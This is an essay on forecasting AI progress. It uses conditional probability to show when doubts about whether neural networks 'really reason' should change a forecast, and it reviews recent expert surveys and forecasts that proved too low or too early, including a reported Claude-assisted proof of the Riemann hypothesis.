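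In the same survey of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and the two shares add up to 118.4%, at least 19 researchers must have held that view while also thinking that AGI would arrive within five years or was already here. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that doubts about current methods don't always lead to late dates.

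The need for a breakthrough matters much more if a forecast covers only ordinary networks. The AAAI survey is directly relevant to such a forecast, but only indirectly relevant to the date of AGI.

In the autumn 2025 survey of the institute's panel, some panellists with low forecasts wrote that pattern matching doesn't extend to deep creativity. This is more useful than saying that models don't reason, because it names an ability the panellists expected models to lack. But it combines two claims, that models only match patterns and that creative work requires something else, and a forecaster could accept the first but reject the second.

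### The missing premise

"It doesn't really reason" is a reason to lower a forecast only if the task requires real reasoning. Probabilities make this premise explicit. Let *R* be the claim that networks will really reason by a certain date, and let *S* be the claim that they will succeed at a certain task by then. Then

P(*S*) = P(*R*) × P(*S* | *R*) + P(not *R*) × P(*S* | not *R*)

P(*S* | *R*) means the chance of success if networks do reason, and P(*S* | not *R*) the chance of success if they don't.

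Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20% chance that networks will reason. She gives them an 80% chance of success if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Her forecast is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%. An optimist who puts the chance of reasoning at 60% but shares her other two estimates gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%. Their disagreement about reasoning accounts for the whole 30-point difference.

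If two forecasters disagree about whether networks reason, but both think the chance of success is 50% either way, both will forecast 50%, and their disagreement won't affect the forecast.

| Success if networks reason | Success if they don't | Critic's forecast (20% chance of reasoning) | Optimist's forecast (60% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

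The gap between the two forecasts always equals the gap between the forecasters' beliefs about reasoning multiplied by how much reasoning changes the chance of success. In the first row this is 40% × 75% = 30 points, and in the second 40% × 20% = 8 points. A long argument about whether networks reason is worth a forecaster's time only if both numbers being multiplied are fairly large.

Critics often argue that neural networks lack real reasoning without saying how much this would affect performance. The effect depends on what they mean by reasoning. If they mean consciousness, lacking it may make almost no difference for most work. If they mean an inner process that works on new cases, lacking it could make a very large difference in a job full of unfamiliar problems and almost none in a job that repeats the same few problems. If they mean contact with the world, lacking it might matter a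 lot for predicting how a damaged bridge will behave and very little for proving theorems.

So the same person can reasonably use the first row of the table for one task and the third for another. Someone might expect neural networks to replace most bookkeepers whether or not the networks reason, but to run a research laboratory only if they do. A forecast for AGI combines many such judgments. Under the strictest definitions, which require a system to succeed at every task, the dispute matters if even one task requires real reasoning.

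Forecasters can also count the same weakness twice. If a forecast extrapolates from the lengths of software tasks that models have completed, any lack of reasoning has already limited those lengths. A critic who lowers the forecast further because models don't reason needs to explain why this weakness will matter more in the future than it has so far, and so slow the trend. For example, longer projects may contain more unfamiliar problems, and a habit that works on short tasks may fail on them.

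### What success should change

The critic gave a 16% chance that networks would reason and succeed, and a 4% chance that they would succeed without reasoning. If a network succeeds, her confidence that it reasons should therefore rise from 20% to 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 80%. If it fails, her confidence should fall to 4 ÷ 80 = 5%, because she gave an 80% chance of failure overall and a 4% chance that networks would reason and still fail.

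Many people respond to an impressive result by saying that the task never required real reasoning. They may be right, as with chess. But if a critic put the chance that a network reasons at 20% before the success and still does afterward, she must now think it was equally likely to succeed with or without reasoning. She then can't consistently keep her low forecasts for similar tasks, because they assumed that networks without reasoning would nearly always fail.

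Mathematics is a good example. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked its respondents about AI solving long-standing problems such as these, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years. LEAP's experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance, while another quarter gave no more than 30%.

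On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers.

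IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. The proof isn't a clear case of AI solving the problem alone, because a critic could fairly argue that a human made the most creative decision, which was where to look.

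Still, anyone who thought that pattern matching could contribute little to such a proof must now accept either that Claude does more than match patterns or that pattern matching can contribute much more to deep mathematics than they believed. Either conclusion should raise their forecasts for other mathematical problems. If they think the choice of approach was what mattered, they can now predict, for example, that no AI will solve another of the seven unless a mathematician chooses the approach.

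The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, and found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI. His reaction is reasonable, since mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. But the accuracy of a forecast only about whether AI will produce a correct proof doesn't depend on whether anyone, human or machine, understands the proof.

### Forecasts that were too low

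In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast AI's top score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

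That test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the combined total. The forecast was clearly too low, but the score makes AI's improvement look larger than it was.

The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long passages. In the spring 2026 survey, it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version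 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Not everyone who forecast AI progress was too cautious. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran its own survey of forecasts for 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on test scores and too low on revenue. These forecasters were generally more optimistic than LEAP's experts, and their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. People who chose to take part in such a survey may have followed AI unusually closely, so it would be rash to conclude that their 2030 date is also about right.

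### Forecasts that were too early

Other forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. He gave no test for this, but the best models of 2025 still couldn't do some things that almost every adult can, such as reliably tell the time from an analogue clock.

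Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. His deadline hasn't passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the company's similar forecast of "powerful AI" more precisely so that it can be scored, and gives it only about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027.

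The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, beginning in 2027. That was the mode, or single most likely year, in the forecast by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median, the date by which he thought the chance was 50%, was already 2028, and the other authors' medians were later. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 to be the date the group expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggested reading the scenario as a picture of unusually fast progress.

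The mode and median of a forecast can differ by years. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 15% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029, and in December the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained that several newspapers overstated the change because they compared the old mode with the new medians.

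Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. By November, all of the group's forecasters thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median at about 2030. The group's main reason, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was a METR report that estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

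Mowshowitz thought that some people were overreacting to the report, and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also noted that much of the discussion treated "research taste", the ability to choose ideas worth pursuing, as the main thing AI companies still need people for. Sceptics mean something similar when they say that pattern matching doesn't extend to deep creativity. But forecasters treat research taste as a skill that AI may have to a greater or lesser degree, so they can ask how good AI is at it and how quickly it is improving.

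### Test scores and real work

Forecasts may have erred in both directions because test scores and performance on real work improve at different rates. The forecasts that underestimated AI were mostly about tests with clear right answers, while those that expected too much too soon were about AI taking over whole jobs or surpassing people in general.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the difference between AI's performance on tests and in real work is large and growing. He compared forecasts based on test results with internal data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, and so miss much of the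 messiness of ordinary work.

His data cover only a few months and two companies, and he had much less information about Anthropic, the company in METR's report. His data and METR's report may also measure different things, since AI can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it rarely completes a long one without help. Still, his argument is a good reason not to raise a forecast for whole jobs by as much as a forecast for the next test score.

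Sceptics can predict how much worse AI systems will do on messy work than on tests, then check whether the gap shrinks. This gives them a better case than a general claim about pattern matching. If the gap does shrink, their forecast is wrong, whether or not the systems understand the work.

This record doesn't show whether people who doubt that models reason make worse forecasts than people who don't. Surveys usually report medians for whole groups, and a group can be too pessimistic for many reasons, including caution about extrapolating a steep curve. The institute says it hopes to identify its most accurate panellists and find out what else they believe. If it asked them for two forecasts, one assuming that networks really reason and one assuming they don't, it could also find out how many of them think the answer affects the forecast.
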